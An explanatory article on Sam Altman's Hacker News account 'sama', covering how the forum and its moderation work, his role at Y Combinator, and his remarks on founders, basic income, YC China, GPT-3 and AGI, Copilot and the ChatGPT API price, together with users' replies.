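# Sam Altman's Hacker News account (sama), from Y Combinator to OpenAI

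## The account, the forum and what survives of the record

Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, has an account on the discussion forum Hacker News under the username "sama". He used it to post links, announce projects and answer other users, often in a sentence or two. From 2014 to 2019 he was president of Y Combinator (YC), the startup investor that owns the forum, so the site's moderators worked for him. People consult the account for his informal remarks on startups, basic income and artificial intelligence, some of them from well before ChatGPT made OpenAI famous, and because other users still bring those remarks up in arguments about him.

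Altman almost certainly writes the account's comments himself. In one, the writer links to an essay on Altman's blog and calls it "my most-read blog post ever". Altman also uses the name "sama" on X, so a quotation credited only to "sama" may come from either site.

### How Hacker News works

Paul Graham, a programmer and co-founder of YC, launched the site as Startup News in February 2007 and renamed it Hacker News that August. A user submits a link or a text, and others comment beneath it; the submission and its comments make up a thread. Readers vote for submissions they find interesting, which gives each one a score in points. According to the Hacker News FAQ, the basic ranking formula divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission. If that power were two, a story would need 400 points after two hours to rank equally with one that had 100 points after one hour. Rank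 also depends on user flags, software against vote abuse, a demotion for overheated discussions, weights on particular accounts or sites, and moderators' decisions, so votes and age alone don't determine a story's position.

Each user has a karma score, roughly the upvotes on everything they have posted minus the downvotes. At 30 points a user can flag a post as not belonging on the site, and at 501 they can downvote comments, though nobody can downvote a story. High karma does not raise a user's posts in the ranking. A post with enough flags becomes "dead", which hides it from everyone except readers who have turned on a setting to see such posts. Moderators and automatic filters can also kill posts. A deleted post, which the author has removed or asked the moderators to remove, stays hidden even with that setting on. Threads close to new comments after two weeks, so anyone who wants to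 dispute an old remark of Altman's must do so in a new thread, usually by quoting him.

Daniel Gackle, who posts as "dang", has been the main public moderator since 2014. Graham (2014), in *Meet the People Taking over Hacker News*, put him in charge of the community and noted that he had already done most of the moderating for eighteen months under another user name. Graham divided his other duties among Kevin Hale, who took over design, Nick Sivo, who continued with the code, and Kat Manalac and Garry Tan, who spoke for YC on the forum. Altman, who was about to take over YC, received no job on the site. His authority over it came from his position above the people who ran it. Scott Bell, or "sctb", moderated alongside Gackle until 2019. In April 2025 Gackle, in *Tell HN*, introduced Tom Howard as a second public moderator after Howard had worked behind the scenes for years.

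### Altman's positions at YC and OpenAI

Altman was a founder in YC's first batch, in the summer of 2005, with a location-sharing app called Loopt, which the financial company Green Dot bought in 2012. Graham began trying to recruit him that year. In *Sam Altman for President*, published on 21 February 2014, Graham (2014) announced that Altman would lead YC from the next batch. Graham wrote that YC needed to grow and that he was not the best person to grow it.

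Altman's presidency of Y Combinator overlapped with the early years of OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory, as Brookings notes in its profile of him. The introduction to Y Combinator's *Sam Altman on How to Build the Future* (2016) lists him as president of YC and co-chairman of OpenAI. In *YC Changes*, Altman listed OpenAI and a basic income project among four groups that YC's research arm was then supporting. When he posted on Hacker News about either project in those years, he was writing about work that YC, the forum's owner, supported.

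On 8 March 2019 YC announced that Altman was stepping down as president to spend more time on artificial intelligence and would remain as chairman (Somerville, 2019, *Sam Altman steps down as president of startup program Y Combinator*, Reuters). On 20 May Altman (2019) named Geoff Ralston as his successor and said he would continue as an adviser, but did not mention a chairmanship. He has been chief executive of OpenAI since 2019, apart from five days in November 2023 after its board dismissed him.

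### Three posts about running the forum

Altman explained his part in the forum's affairs on YC's blog rather than through his Hacker News account. *An Update on Hacker News* (Altman, 2014), the first of three posts, appeared on 10 November 2014 and described two changes to flagging. It now took fewer flags to kill an inappropriate comment, and the site had begun to label comments and stories killed by users' flags. The team had also tried having the software kill any comment with enough downvotes. Many users objected that this punished unpopular opinions too harshly, since downvoted comments already fade on the page, and the team withdrew the change.

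In the same post, Altman answered a question about new users from groups that the technology industry has historically marginalised, who lacked the karma to downvote abusive comments. He said the team was experimenting with a lower threshold, but that flagging, which needed only 30 karma, was the better remedy. He also reported that traffic had risen by about 30% in six months and said he would "like to think" that better discussion was the main reason. The only evidence he gave for this was comments from users who felt the quality had improved.

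The second post, *New Hacker News Guideline* (Altman, 2015), published on 3 April 2015, added "Avoid gratuitous negativity" to the site's guidelines. Altman defined this as negativity that adds nothing of substance to a comment, and he included all forms of meanness. Substantive criticism was still welcome if it was respectful. He conceded that the guidelines had always excluded gratuitously negative comments, so the new line was a clarification. The team had tried it the year before in the rules for Show HN, where people present their own work. It carried no new penalty, and users were to enforce it by gently reminding one another.

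The reasons he gave were partly those of an investor. He argued that new ideas are fragile, and that a pile of hostile comments might lead someone to abandon a project that would have become the next Airbnb, one of YC's successes. He wanted the forum to "help startups and people doing new work, not hurt them". The rule protected every user, whether or not YC had funded them, but it also suited YC, whose business depended on people continuing to start companies. Altman also said that the growth of this kind of comment was what he had liked least about the site's expansion. He ended by promising a further project, code-named "Modnesty", which would hand more of the moderating to users.

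Altman and Gackle introduced Modnesty, short for "moderation amnesty", in a joint post on 29 September 2015. Gackle explained that some posts end up dead when they should not, because banned accounts sometimes post good comments, filters make mistakes, and users sometimes flag unfairly. Users with at least 30 karma could now click a "vouch" link on a dead post, and the software would restore it once enough of them had done so. The moderators would review each restored post and withdraw the right to vouch from anyone who abused it. Gackle presented the feature as an experiment that the team might drop, but it is still part of the site.

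In his half of the post *Two HN Announcements*, Altman (2015) took Hacker News out of YC's investment branch and made it a separate, autonomous unit. He called full editorial independence vital and said the change merely made existing practice official. Gackle would report directly to Altman but could choose at any time to report to YC's Board of Overseers instead. Altman did not expect to be very involved except as "an enthusiastic user".

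That last provision gave the moderator a way around the president if the two ever fell out, which protected him when moderating threads about his own boss. But both reporting lines ended inside YC, and the post did not address ownership. According to the Hacker News FAQ, YC still owns and funds the forum and receives three things from it. Job ads and launches from YC-funded startups appear on the front page, and YC alumni see other YC founders' names in orange. The moderators say their team is editorially independent and have a separate rule for stories about YC.

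### What survives of the account's activity

Another website stored copies of the account's submission and comment lists on 5 February 2026. The submission list shows the thirty most recent submissions, dated from 31 October 2016 to 5 November 2021. Nineteen are from 2017, one is from 2020, and the other years have two or three each.

Twelve of the nineteen submissions from 2017 are sessions of Startup School, a free online course that YC ran and Altman had said he would teach. He posted all twelve between 13 April and 12 June. The list stops at thirty entries, with a link to older ones, so it doesn't show whether 2017 was busier than his first years as president. His submissions did decline afterwards, with twenty-five of the thirty made before YC announced his departure in March 2019 and only five in the nearly seven years that followed.

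At least twenty-four of the thirty link to something Altman had a stake in or was involved with: YC's sites, his own blog, OpenAI and the personal site of its co-founder Greg Brockman, or the fusion company Helion, of which Altman has been chairman. A YC page on carbon removal from October 2018 reached 1,187 points and 660 comments, and his January 2017 essay *Time to Take a Stand* reached 1,131 points and 992 comments. But his position did not guarantee a large vote. Nine of the thirty never reached ten points, including seven from 2017, when he was running the company that owned the site. The most recent, about Helion's $500 million fundraising, has one point and no comments.

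The comments are harder to date. The newest entry in the stored comment list for sama is a single line about making "a little money" on something, and the copy doesn't date it. The best clue is a reply in which another user welcomes Altman back and jokes that he has kept a promise to dang for about 611 days since an earlier comment. The most likely date is the beginning of March 2023. On the first of that month, OpenAI opened the model behind ChatGPT to developers through an API, a service that lets their programs send requests to a model for a fee. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI*, recorded at the time that it charged a tenth of the price of its previous leading model. A remark about a small profit would fit a discussion of that price. Counting back 611 days puts the earlier comment at the end of June 2021. These dates are consistent, but the evidence is circumstantial until someone checks the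 comment's own page.

If March 2023 is right, no later comment from the account was still visible in February 2026, almost three years later. That gap includes the week in November 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then took him back. The stored lists do not cover anything he may have posted after 5 February 2026.

The account's creation date and karma appear on its profile page but in neither list. A public dataset of forum users on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, has fields for both, along with the item numbers of each user's posts. Its newest accounts date from the first half of 2023. The dataset could help establish when Altman joined, but any karma figure in it would now be out of date.

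### Attributing and checking the comments

The stored comment list also lacks usernames, which is a more serious defect than its missing dates. On Hacker News, a user's comment page shows replies beneath each comment, with names and indentation to distinguish the speakers. The stored copy has neither. In one passage, Altman spends four paragraphs explaining why he is excited about basic income. The next paragraph, a prediction that basic income will "send vast swaths of average people to entertainment and drugs", is by another user who disagrees with him, and dozens more comments by strangers follow. A reader who searched the page for a phrase could easily attribute to Altman the opposite of what he believed.

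Only the first comment in each thread on that page can safely be counted as his. The copy does not mark where threads start, so the reader has to judge this from the content. The rule does not apply to other kinds of page. For example, Graham once answered a user who wondered whether hostile press coverage had prompted his departure from YC. One stored copy of the exchange on Hacker News has no names and opens with that user's comment. A copy of the individual comment page shows that Graham, posting as pg (2014), wrote on 25 February 2014 that he and Altman had already agreed on the handover by then.

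For that reason, a quotation from Altman needs to be checked against the comment's own page, which shows the author's name, the date and a link to the comment he was answering, or against the forum's public data. A copy on another site is useful mainly for finding the original. The forum's search service, Algolia, also helps with finding it. Willison (2024), in *Hacker News homepage with links to comments ordered by most recent first*, describes how to enter a story's number and get its comments in order of date. Such checking is less common than it could be because comments are easy to lose track of. Luu, in *HN*, compiled a list of good ones because people refer to blog posts years later while "comments mostly disappear".

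The stored list may also be missing comments that were deleted. Users can delete their own posts, and the moderators handle individual requests, although they try not to erase whole account histories because that would leave gaps in the threads. A comment's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that Altman never wrote it.

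## What Altman wrote about startups, work and basic income

In May 2015, a little over a year after taking over YC, Altman joined a Hacker News argument about how long people should expect to stay with a company. The argument began with a post by Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe.

### Ten years at one company

In *Leaving Stripe*, Brockman wrote that he had left college to join Stripe's founding team and had helped the company grow from four people to nearly 250. By 2015 it no longer depended on him in any particular role, and he wanted to build something of his own. He quoted Altman's remark that "life is not a dress rehearsal" in support of leaving.

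The user geetarista (2015) submitted *Leaving Stripe* to the forum on 6 May, and it received 297 points and 70 comments. Some commenters wished Brockman well, but more than half of the comments were part of an argument about YC asking founders why they want to work on their company for the next ten years. The user who started the argument wondered what the question was worth if even the founders of the most successful startups did not want to stay that long.

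Altman wrote a long reply. The stored copy of the thread has no usernames, so this attribution rests on the writer's statement that he ran his own company for more than seven years, which nearly matches a comment labelled as sama's in the same thread. He pointed out that Brockman was not a founder of Stripe, and that founders had stayed 17 years at Google, 11 at Facebook, 8 at Dropbox and 7 at Airbnb. He agreed that nobody should spend ten years on a company that isn't working, but thought that people who plan on only a couple of years are unlikely to create anything important. He said he took the same long-term approach to his jobs and investments, and had held some Apple shares for 17 years. He called his own company "an ok but certainly not huge success".

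The list of founders was weaker evidence than it looked, because all four companies had succeeded and two were not yet ten years old. One user made a similar objection, arguing that people will stay at a company worth $250 billion and leave a mediocre one, so an investor who asks about ten years learns only that founders follow their interests. This user thought the first one to three years mattered most, because founders are most tempted to give up then.

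Other users tested the rule on particular cases. One thought founders should plan on at least five or ten years, and asked for examples of successful startups whose founders had left early. foobarqux offered PayPal. The user rezistik, probably the one who had asked, worked out that PayPal's founders had sold it after about four years and accepted the example, but thought it a special case. A founder three years into a company described a harder case. The business had changed direction several times and was growing, but the founder's job was no longer one they would have applied for, and a replacement was ready. Altman's advice to start with a long plan doesn't help much there, since a company can change even if the founder's plan was sincere. Another founder, in the sixth year of a startup, supported the rule, saying that thinking long term had kept the team working on revenue instead of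 on raising money.

Then someone asked sarcastically whether Altman had applied to YC himself and told the interviewers that he planned to sell his company within a year or so and become one of them. sama (2015) answered that he had gone through YC and run the company for seven years, and that if it had been going better he would have been "happy to run it for 3 more". The good-humoured reply fits the exception he had made for companies that aren't working. It also partly supports the point of the user who had said that people stay for as long as staying looks worthwhile.

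Another branch of the thread ended in a dispute about the forum's rules. Several people argued over whether a question meant for founders was relevant to Brockman, who had been an early employee. One user called the distinction pedantic in his case. Someone replied that the question was irrelevant and told the user to stop taking the thread off topic. The user asked what would be different if Brockman had been a founder. They also asked whether anything they had written was "gratuitously negative", the wording of the guideline Altman had announced a month before. The person who answered offered to discuss it by email at hn@ycombinator.com and declined to continue in public.

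That address suggests that the writer was a moderator or someone else on YC's staff, though the copy doesn't include a name. Nobody had accused the user of breaking the guideline, but the worry was reasonable because the user had been criticising a question from YC's interviews, and the person deciding what was on topic apparently worked for YC. The user never got an answer in the thread.

Brockman, who had left Stripe to look for a new company, co-founded OpenAI with Altman later that year. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026) introduces him as its president, so he has now been there for more than ten years. On 7 March 2017 Altman submitted an essay about him to Hacker News, titled "Greg", which drew 376 points and 91 comments. In the copy reprinted in A Letter Day's *Letter #139*, Altman begins by naming Brockman as his answer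 to people who ask what an ideal cofounder looks like.

### Basic income and being born lucky

In January 2019, Altman gave much the same advice about the long term in *How To Be Successful*, which sets out thirteen thoughts on how people achieve unusual success, among them working hard, owning things that grow in value, and making it easy to take risks. He recommended bets that lose little if they fail and return a hundred times the stake if they work, and suggested keeping one's life cheap and flexible to make them possible. He addressed this advice to people who already had their "basic obligations covered", and said at the start that everything in the essay is easier after reaching a baseline of success "through privilege or effort".

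sama submitted the essay to the forum on 24 January, and it reached 894 points and 299 comments. In the thread he wrote about people who do not have that baseline. The biggest reason he was excited about basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions attached, was that it would free more people to take risks. Without it, he argued, anyone not born lucky has to "claw your way up for awhile" before attempting anything large, and for someone born into extreme poverty this is very hard. He called the uneven spread of opportunity a shame and a waste. He had seen people succeed from very bad starting points, so he knew it was possible, but he added that he would not be where he was if he had not been "born incredibly lucky".

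Another user liked this comment and asked him to put it in the essay. sama replied that he had added it as a footnote. The footnote is still there, introduced as a comment he wrote on HN, which confirms that the comment is his. The thirteen points are still about what an individual can do.

Altman also linked to an older essay of his, and one user answered that such lists never change anybody. This user thought driven people get their drive from their parents and childhood, and that telling others to work harder is useless. Someone who had grown up below the poverty line and moved more than twenty times before turning eighteen partly disagreed. Hardship had pushed this person to get out, though a brother and sister had responded to it by giving up. The same person had turned down a free place at Columbia University, unsure how to pay for the move, the holidays and incidental costs. Help was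 available, but there was nothing about it in the acceptance letter. This resembles the waste Altman had described, and a modest sum would have prevented it.

### The users' objections

The basic income comment drew dozens of replies, many of them about idleness. One user described acquaintances who lived on unemployment insurance until it ran out and did not look for work. The user feared that a basic income would keep such people idle permanently, and that if taxpayers eventually refused to pay for it, the government would cancel it and leave them with nothing. Another replied that such people already find ways not to work, so a basic income would not create more of them. A third pointed out that existing benefits are hard to get because claimants face paperwork, misinformation and shame, and more people will claim if those obstacles are removed. Supporters of basic income see this as an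 advantage, since the same obstacles keep out people who need the money.

Some users questioned whether idleness was a problem. One saw nothing holy about work and doubted that a well-paid programmer moving bytes around contributes much more to society than someone on a couch. Another replied that they didn't mind how other people spent their days but objected to being forced to pay for it. A commenter from a bad neighbourhood thought that the ambitious people Altman had in mind were a small minority whom Hacker News users knew. Others doubted that money alone would give anyone the education to take a "big swing", or thought that poverty builds the determination to succeed.

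Altman had already conceded part of the point about idleness. When YC advertised for a basic income researcher in January 2016, he told BuzzFeed News (2016) that "some people will do nothing" and that others would create "incredible new wealth". So the disagreement was about how many people would do each, as one user in the 2019 thread noted.

One user asked whether inflation would cancel out the payment. In the fullest reply, another user argued that prices rise only when spending outruns what the economy can produce, so the government should raise the payment gradually and stop when the central bank could no longer keep prices stable. A different user thought that printing the money would cause inflation but that taxing and redistributing it, in theory, would not. The first of these two denied that taxes make any difference. That goes too far, because a tax that makes those who pay it spend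 less leaves more goods for everyone else to buy, although a tax falling mostly on savings would do less of this.

The stored comment list has no reply from Altman to any of these objections. One user thought the only way to find out was to try it, and was glad that YC was doing so.

### What the cash trial found

YC's research arm, later renamed OpenResearch, ran that trial with Altman's backing. Eva Vivalt, Elizabeth Rhodes and colleagues published the results on work in July 2024 as *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*. They randomly assigned 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois to receive an unconditional $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 received $50 a month as the comparison group.

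Excluding the payments, people who got $1,000 a month earned about $1,500 a year less than the comparison group. Their labour market participation was 2 percentage points lower, and they worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount. The largest part of the freed time went to leisure, and the researchers found no improvement in job quality.

Payments of $12,000 a year shortened the working week by a little over an hour, which doesn't support the users who expected people to give up work in large numbers. The results also support Altman's argument less than he might have hoped. Recipients showed more interest in starting a business, but the study found no clear increase in the number who did. The trial may understate any increase, because people who know the money will stop after three years have less reason to leave a job for a business that could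 take years to succeed. It also couldn't settle the questions about inflation and cost, because it paid only a thousand people and did so without raising taxes.

### Politics, China and criticism of YC

When Altman wrote about politics, he mostly asked other people to act. On 28 January 2017 he submitted his essay "Time to Take a Stand", about President Trump's order suspending the US refugee programme and barring citizens of seven Muslim-majority countries for at least 90 days. Business Insider's *Top Silicon Valley investor calls on tech CEOs to speak out against Trump's immigration order* recounts that he called the order "tantamount to a Muslim ban". He wanted more technology executives to oppose it unequivocally and more employees to push them to do so.

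The essay drew about nine comments for every ten points, compared with about three for *How To Be Successful*, probably because people had more to argue about. The stored comment list goes back only to January 2019, so it can't show whether Altman answered anyone in the 2017 thread. He returned to the subject nine years later in a note to OpenAI's staff. According to Bloomberg's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026), he wrote that immigration enforcement in Minneapolis was "going too far", while technology workers were urging their chief executives to speak up.

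YC's decision to open a branch in China was also contentious. Altman (2018), in *YC China + Qi Lu*, announced on 14 August that Qi Lu, whom he had been trying to recruit for years, would launch and run it. He wrote that YC wanted to enable more innovation than any other company and to have the benefits "fairly spread throughout humanity". He submitted the announcement to Hacker News, where it drew 351 points and 345 comments. Critics asked how that aim could fit with doing business under a government that censored its citizens and was detaining Uyghurs in camps, and some predicted that YC would have to keep quiet about both. Others replied that Chinese founders are not their government, or that people who buy phones made in China were in no position to object. YC later gave up the branch, and Lu continued it independently as MiraclePlus (KrASIA, *Ex-YC China head Lu Qi on spinning off Y Combinator's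 Chinese arm*).

The clearest complaint about Altman's silence came five months after the announcement, in a thread about the guide for new founders that he had written for YC. The user navinsylvester had resubmitted the guide in mid-January 2019, in *Startup Playbook (2015)*. Altman (2015) explained in *Startup Playbook* that it was meant to collect YC's advice to its companies in one place. In 2019 he reread it for the first time in years, told the thread that it needed rewriting, and promised to try after finishing a "forgotten Part II". Users offered drawings and a page layout, and asked which parts had aged worst. The guide is still on YC's site, dated November 2015.

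Beneath that promise, a user called mr_puzzled asked Altman to come by more often and answer criticism. The user thought the China decision was probably reasonable but was disappointed that YC was starting to behave like any big company, "staying silent on controversial topics". One person replied that Altman was hopefully busy doing his job. Another said that people in the technology industry had tried speaking openly about controversial subjects, and some had had their lives ruined. A copy of the thread made in April 2024 has no answer from Altman.

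About a week later he published *How To Be Successful*, in which he says that he used to hate criticism but now tries to listen to it on the assumption that it is true, and then decides whether to act. He could do this without replying publicly. He acted on at least one Hacker News comment, though it was an easy suggestion to accept rather than a criticism. He opened his 2017 annual letter to the YC community by saying that he was writing it in response to that comment.

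Altman's comment on leaving the YC presidency, which must date from around the announcement in March 2019, is warmer and less specific than his advice to founders. Another user had apparently praised some of YC's partners, and Altman replied that the whole partnership was "incredible" and did not get nearly enough credit. He added that Michael, presumably Michael Seibel, who ran YC's startup programme, was amazing. Altman also wrote that he would still be involved and would "ensure we continue to take risks and grow". He seems to have expected to keep some authority at YC, but by 20 May he was describing his future role there as an adviser.

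## What Altman wrote about AI and OpenAI

When Altman stepped down as president of YC in March 2019, he had been helping to lead OpenAI for more than three years. Only about half a dozen of his Hacker News comments about AI survive, and they all seem to date from between 2020 and 2023. The longest is about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, and how far it was from artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

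### OpenAI's promises at its launch

Chief technology officer Greg Brockman, research director Ilya Sutskever and the rest of the team announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the text for the Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the risks of powerful technologies. Altman and Elon Musk were co-chairs. YC's research arm and YC co-founder Jessica Livingston were donors, and another YC co-founder, Trevor Blackwell, was a founding member of OpenAI's technical team. The donors had committed $1 billion in total, though OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

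OpenAI promised to work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and, as a nonprofit, to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, though it did not promise to publish everything. It would also share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. It wanted AI to be distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that passage the next day. The word "safely" left OpenAI free to hold back anything it thought dangerous, but OpenAI made no similar exception about money. The founders wrote that they believed both the goal and the structure were right.

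They also wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach, because the field had surprised people before. Early researchers had expected that solving chess would teach them how to build human-level intelligence, but the solution turned out to be a search through a huge number of moves. The founders wanted a leading research institution to be ready when human-level AI arrived, and able to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. Altman had been blunter in an email to Musk that June, proposing that the mission be to create "the first general AI" and use it for individual empowerment.

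OpenAI's launch was the biggest story on Hacker News that day, with 1,107 points and 376 comments, according to Andrej Karpathy's *HN Time Capsule*. The next highest-scoring story, with 344 points and 171 comments, was an article about how Musk and YC planned to stop computers from taking over. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, collected these figures ten years later for a project in which a language model graded the old discussions (Karpathy, 2025, *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*). Altman's stored comments start too late to show whether he joined the launch thread.

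### The profit-making company

On 11 March 2019, three days after YC announced Altman's departure, OpenAI said it was creating a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP. Its investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. This was a large change to the structure the founders had endorsed in 2015. Irpan (2020) wrote down his opinion in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing* the next day but did not share it widely for more than a year, because "lots of people were yelling" and he did not want to get caught up in it.

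Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN* lists the Hacker News thread about the new company at 269 points. The thread about Microsoft's decision to invest $1 billion in OpenAI that July reached 1,119, slightly more than the original launch. The stored list of Altman's comments has none from either thread. It runs from newest to oldest, and the next entry after his farewell to YC's partners is about a video of an OpenAI demonstration, apparently from 2020. A user had mistaken the presenter for Altman, who replied that it was his colleague Sam McCandlish, who had also done the project. Altman may have deleted something from the months between, but he more likely stayed out of both discussions.

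Other people from OpenAI did defend the change on the forum. When the company opened its first commercial API in June 2020, giving developers paid access to GPT-3, one user objected that a nonprofit needs sponsors rather than investors, who are owed a profit. Someone from OpenAI answered that the capped-profit company had a fiduciary duty to the charter instead. This may have been Brockman, since another user in the thread thanked a "Greg" for a different answer.

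Users also argued about whether a model available only through OpenAI's servers was open in any useful sense. Critics pointed out that customers had no say in how OpenAI trained the model and could adapt it only within limits. Defenders replied that hardly anyone could afford the computers to run a model of that size, so an API would reach more people than a download would. Both sides were right about the facts. The API let more people use GPT-3, but in 2015 the founders had also talked about sharing the research itself.

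### GPT-3 and the distance to AGI

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. The largest version had 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. People were most surprised that it could attempt a new task from a written instruction or a few examples, without further training. In the June 2020 thread, one user concluded that AGI was less than three years away, at least for tasks done in text.

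Another user thought GPT-3 had no understanding and only processed words superficially, and offered a test. If someone takes a water bottle out of a backpack so that "it" will be lighter, "it" means the backpack, but if they do so that "it" will be handy, "it" means the bottle. The user argued that statistics about language could not give the answer without some knowledge of physical objects. Someone replied that GPT-3's developers had already tested it on questions of this type.

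Altman's view was somewhere between these two. He thought people should be impressed but also "recognize the distance from here to AGI". He found some of the model's capabilities quite surprising, but thought it was "clearly missing something fundamental relative to human understanding". His comment must date from around 2020, because he says OpenAI wrote its charter two years earlier, and the charter came out in April 2018.

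He then wrote that it is difficult to predict when AGI will happen because it is difficult to define AGI or say which pieces are still missing. He concluded that the responsible thing was to treat near-term AGI as a real possibility and prepare for it. He was more confident that very powerful tools short of AGI would come first, in the next few years, and would still change a lot. He welcomed them because people had been "waiting long enough for a new tech platform".

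Altman's argument for preparing for AGI despite the uncertainty holds up well because it doesn't depend on AGI being likely soon. If the possible harm is enormous and preparing takes fairly few resources, a small chance is reason enough to prepare. His argument about how far away AGI was is weaker. He could see that GPT-3 fell short of human understanding, but if he couldn't say what was missing, he couldn't say how much work it would take to add it.

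The comment links to the charter but doesn't otherwise explain what preparing would involve. In the charter, OpenAI commits to doing the research needed to make AGI safe. It also commits to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to AGI first. OpenAI also expects to publish less of its work over time for safety and security reasons, which is a more explicit version of the exception the founders had allowed for in 2015.

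In a slightly later comment, Altman conceded that the word "understand" was "up for debate" when applied to a model, but he thought the system he was discussing was clearly learning something. He considered it significant that a model could learn general structure so well from unlabelled data, which nobody has marked with the right answers. The stored list does not identify the system. The remark helps to explain his position on GPT-3, because he could accept that a model was learning something real and still think it lacked an essential part of human understanding.

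### The users who disagreed

One user told Altman that he did not know how far away AGI was, and that he was confusing the gap in ability between GPT-3 and an AGI with the number of years it would take to close. The user's example was the chatbots on AIM, an instant-messaging service popular around 2000. Anyone who had used the difference in ability between those bots and GPT-3 to estimate the time between them would have guessed far too long. The user thought that picking at things this particular model couldn't do missed the big picture.

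This is a good argument against a claim that AGI must be far off because GPT-3 makes mistakes, but Altman had not made that claim. He had written that the date was hard to predict and might be near, which is close to the user's own view. Still, "distance" suggests time as well as ability, and someone who read only his opening sentence could easily have been reassured.

Another user asked why Altman was trying to create an AGI. The user claimed that anyone who had thought seriously about it put the chance of an event on the scale of human extinction at about 20%, if not higher, and compared AGI developers to a person who stockpiles nuclear warheads in a basement without being sure they won't go off when completed. The user argued that nobody knew how to control an AGI and that there was a credible chance it would kill everyone. Since the people working on it were easy to identify, the user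 asked why they shouldn't be arrested immediately and tried for crimes against humanity.

The 20% figure was much too confident. People who have studied the risk give estimates from almost nothing to near certainty, and the user went on to write that nobody knew the percentage. The comparison with warheads is also imperfect, since a warhead is a finished weapon and governments already have laws against owning one. But the user's question doesn't depend on the figure or the comparison. A much smaller chance of extinction would still call for a justification, and Altman's comment didn't contain one. He had explained why people should prepare for AGI, but someone could agree with that and still think nobody should build it. The benefits he described came from tools that were not AGI.

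One person in the thread answered that China or other countries would build AGI if the United States did not, and accepted that there were many parallels with nuclear weapons. The answer is unsigned, so it can't be attributed to Altman, and it's impossible to tell whether he replied to either objection. He had made a similar argument privately in May 2015, when he wrote in another email to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would therefore be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

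Another commenter in the thread challenged that reasoning. They wanted a serious discussion of international treaties and took some hope from the fact that the world seemed to have banned human cloning, even though Dolly the sheep was born in the 1990s. They also worried that with exponential growth, any early action looks like an overreaction and any late action fails, as had just happened with the coronavirus. Cloning shows that governments can hold back from something technically possible, but it is an easier case than AI. A country gains little money or military power by cloning people, and a government has more reason to break an agreement when it expects its rivals to gain a lot.

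Altman later became much more confident that OpenAI could build AGI. In January 2025, he wrote in his blog essay *Reflections* that the company now knew how to build it "as we have traditionally understood it". That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He still found AGI hard to define, and in August 2025 he told CNBC that it was not a very useful term.

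### "AI FTW!"

One of the tools Altman had predicted arrived about a year after his comment on GPT-3. On 29 June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, announced a preview of Copilot, which suggests code while a programmer types. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model. Tsai (2021), in *GitHub Copilot*, quoted Nat Friedman, GitHub's chief executive, as saying GitHub had worked closely with OpenAI on Copilot for a year.

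Altman's next comment was "AI FTW!" ("FTW" means "for the win"). He asked dang not to ban him for a low-quality comment and promised not to make a habit of it.

This comment was almost certainly about Copilot. The user who congratulated Altman in 2023 on keeping his promise linked to it as Hacker News item 27680498. Tsai linked to the forum's Copilot thread, item 27676266. Hacker News numbers submissions and comments in a single sequence, so Altman posted his comment a few thousand items after the thread opened, probably within a day. A cheer for AI from the head of OpenAI also fits this thread better than the others open at the time.

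The Copilot thread had 1,225 comments by the following day, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2021), and people there and on Reddit were again arguing about whether AI would replace developers. Altman's 2020 comment had included reasons that people could dispute, but his comment on Copilot simply cheered a product that his own company had helped to make.

### "We make a little money on it!"

Altman's remark about making "a little money" probably dates from the launch of the ChatGPT API on 1 March 2023. That was 610 days after Copilot's launch, which fits the gap of about 611 days between his two comments.

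Altman didn't explain what "it" was. OpenAI also launched a second service that day, Whisper, which turns speech into text. Willison (2023), in *1st March 2023*, gave its price as 36 cents per hour of audio. But the ChatGPT price attracted much more surprise, so Altman was probably answering that.

OpenAI charged for the model by the token, a piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. A thousand tokens come to roughly 750 English words. The price covered both what a developer sent and what the model wrote back. The data scientist Max Woolf, posting as minimaxir, traced how quickly the price had fallen. In 2021 OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens for GPT-3. It cut this to $0.02 in August 2022, and the ChatGPT model cost $0.002. A dollar that had bought about 12,500 words in 2021 now bought about 375,000.

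Woolf had expected OpenAI to charge double for the ChatGPT model because of the excitement about it. When the price came out, he wrote on Reddit, as minimaxir, that he had "no idea how OpenAI can make money on this". He thought it had to be a loss leader, a product sold below cost to win customers or keep rivals out. Altman's comment contradicts that explanation, although there is no evidence that Altman was replying to Woolf.

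OpenAI wrote in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* that it had cut the cost of ChatGPT by 90% since December and was passing the savings on to developers. If so, a price of $0.002 per 1,000 tokens would be profitable as long as the December cost was below $0.02, which was what OpenAI was charging for its best GPT-3 model at the time. It's plausible that OpenAI was not selling that model at a loss and that ChatGPT cost about as much to run, in which case OpenAI would make a small profit on each request. But OpenAI did not publish this cost, so outsiders couldn't check.

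Even if Altman was right, he probably meant only the profit left after paying for the computers that answered each request. That profit may not have covered the cost of training the model, the researchers' salaries or the next model. If OpenAI kept a tenth of the price, or 20 cents per million tokens, it would have to sell 50 trillion tokens to recover $10 million of training costs. Users later argued at length about these wider costs.

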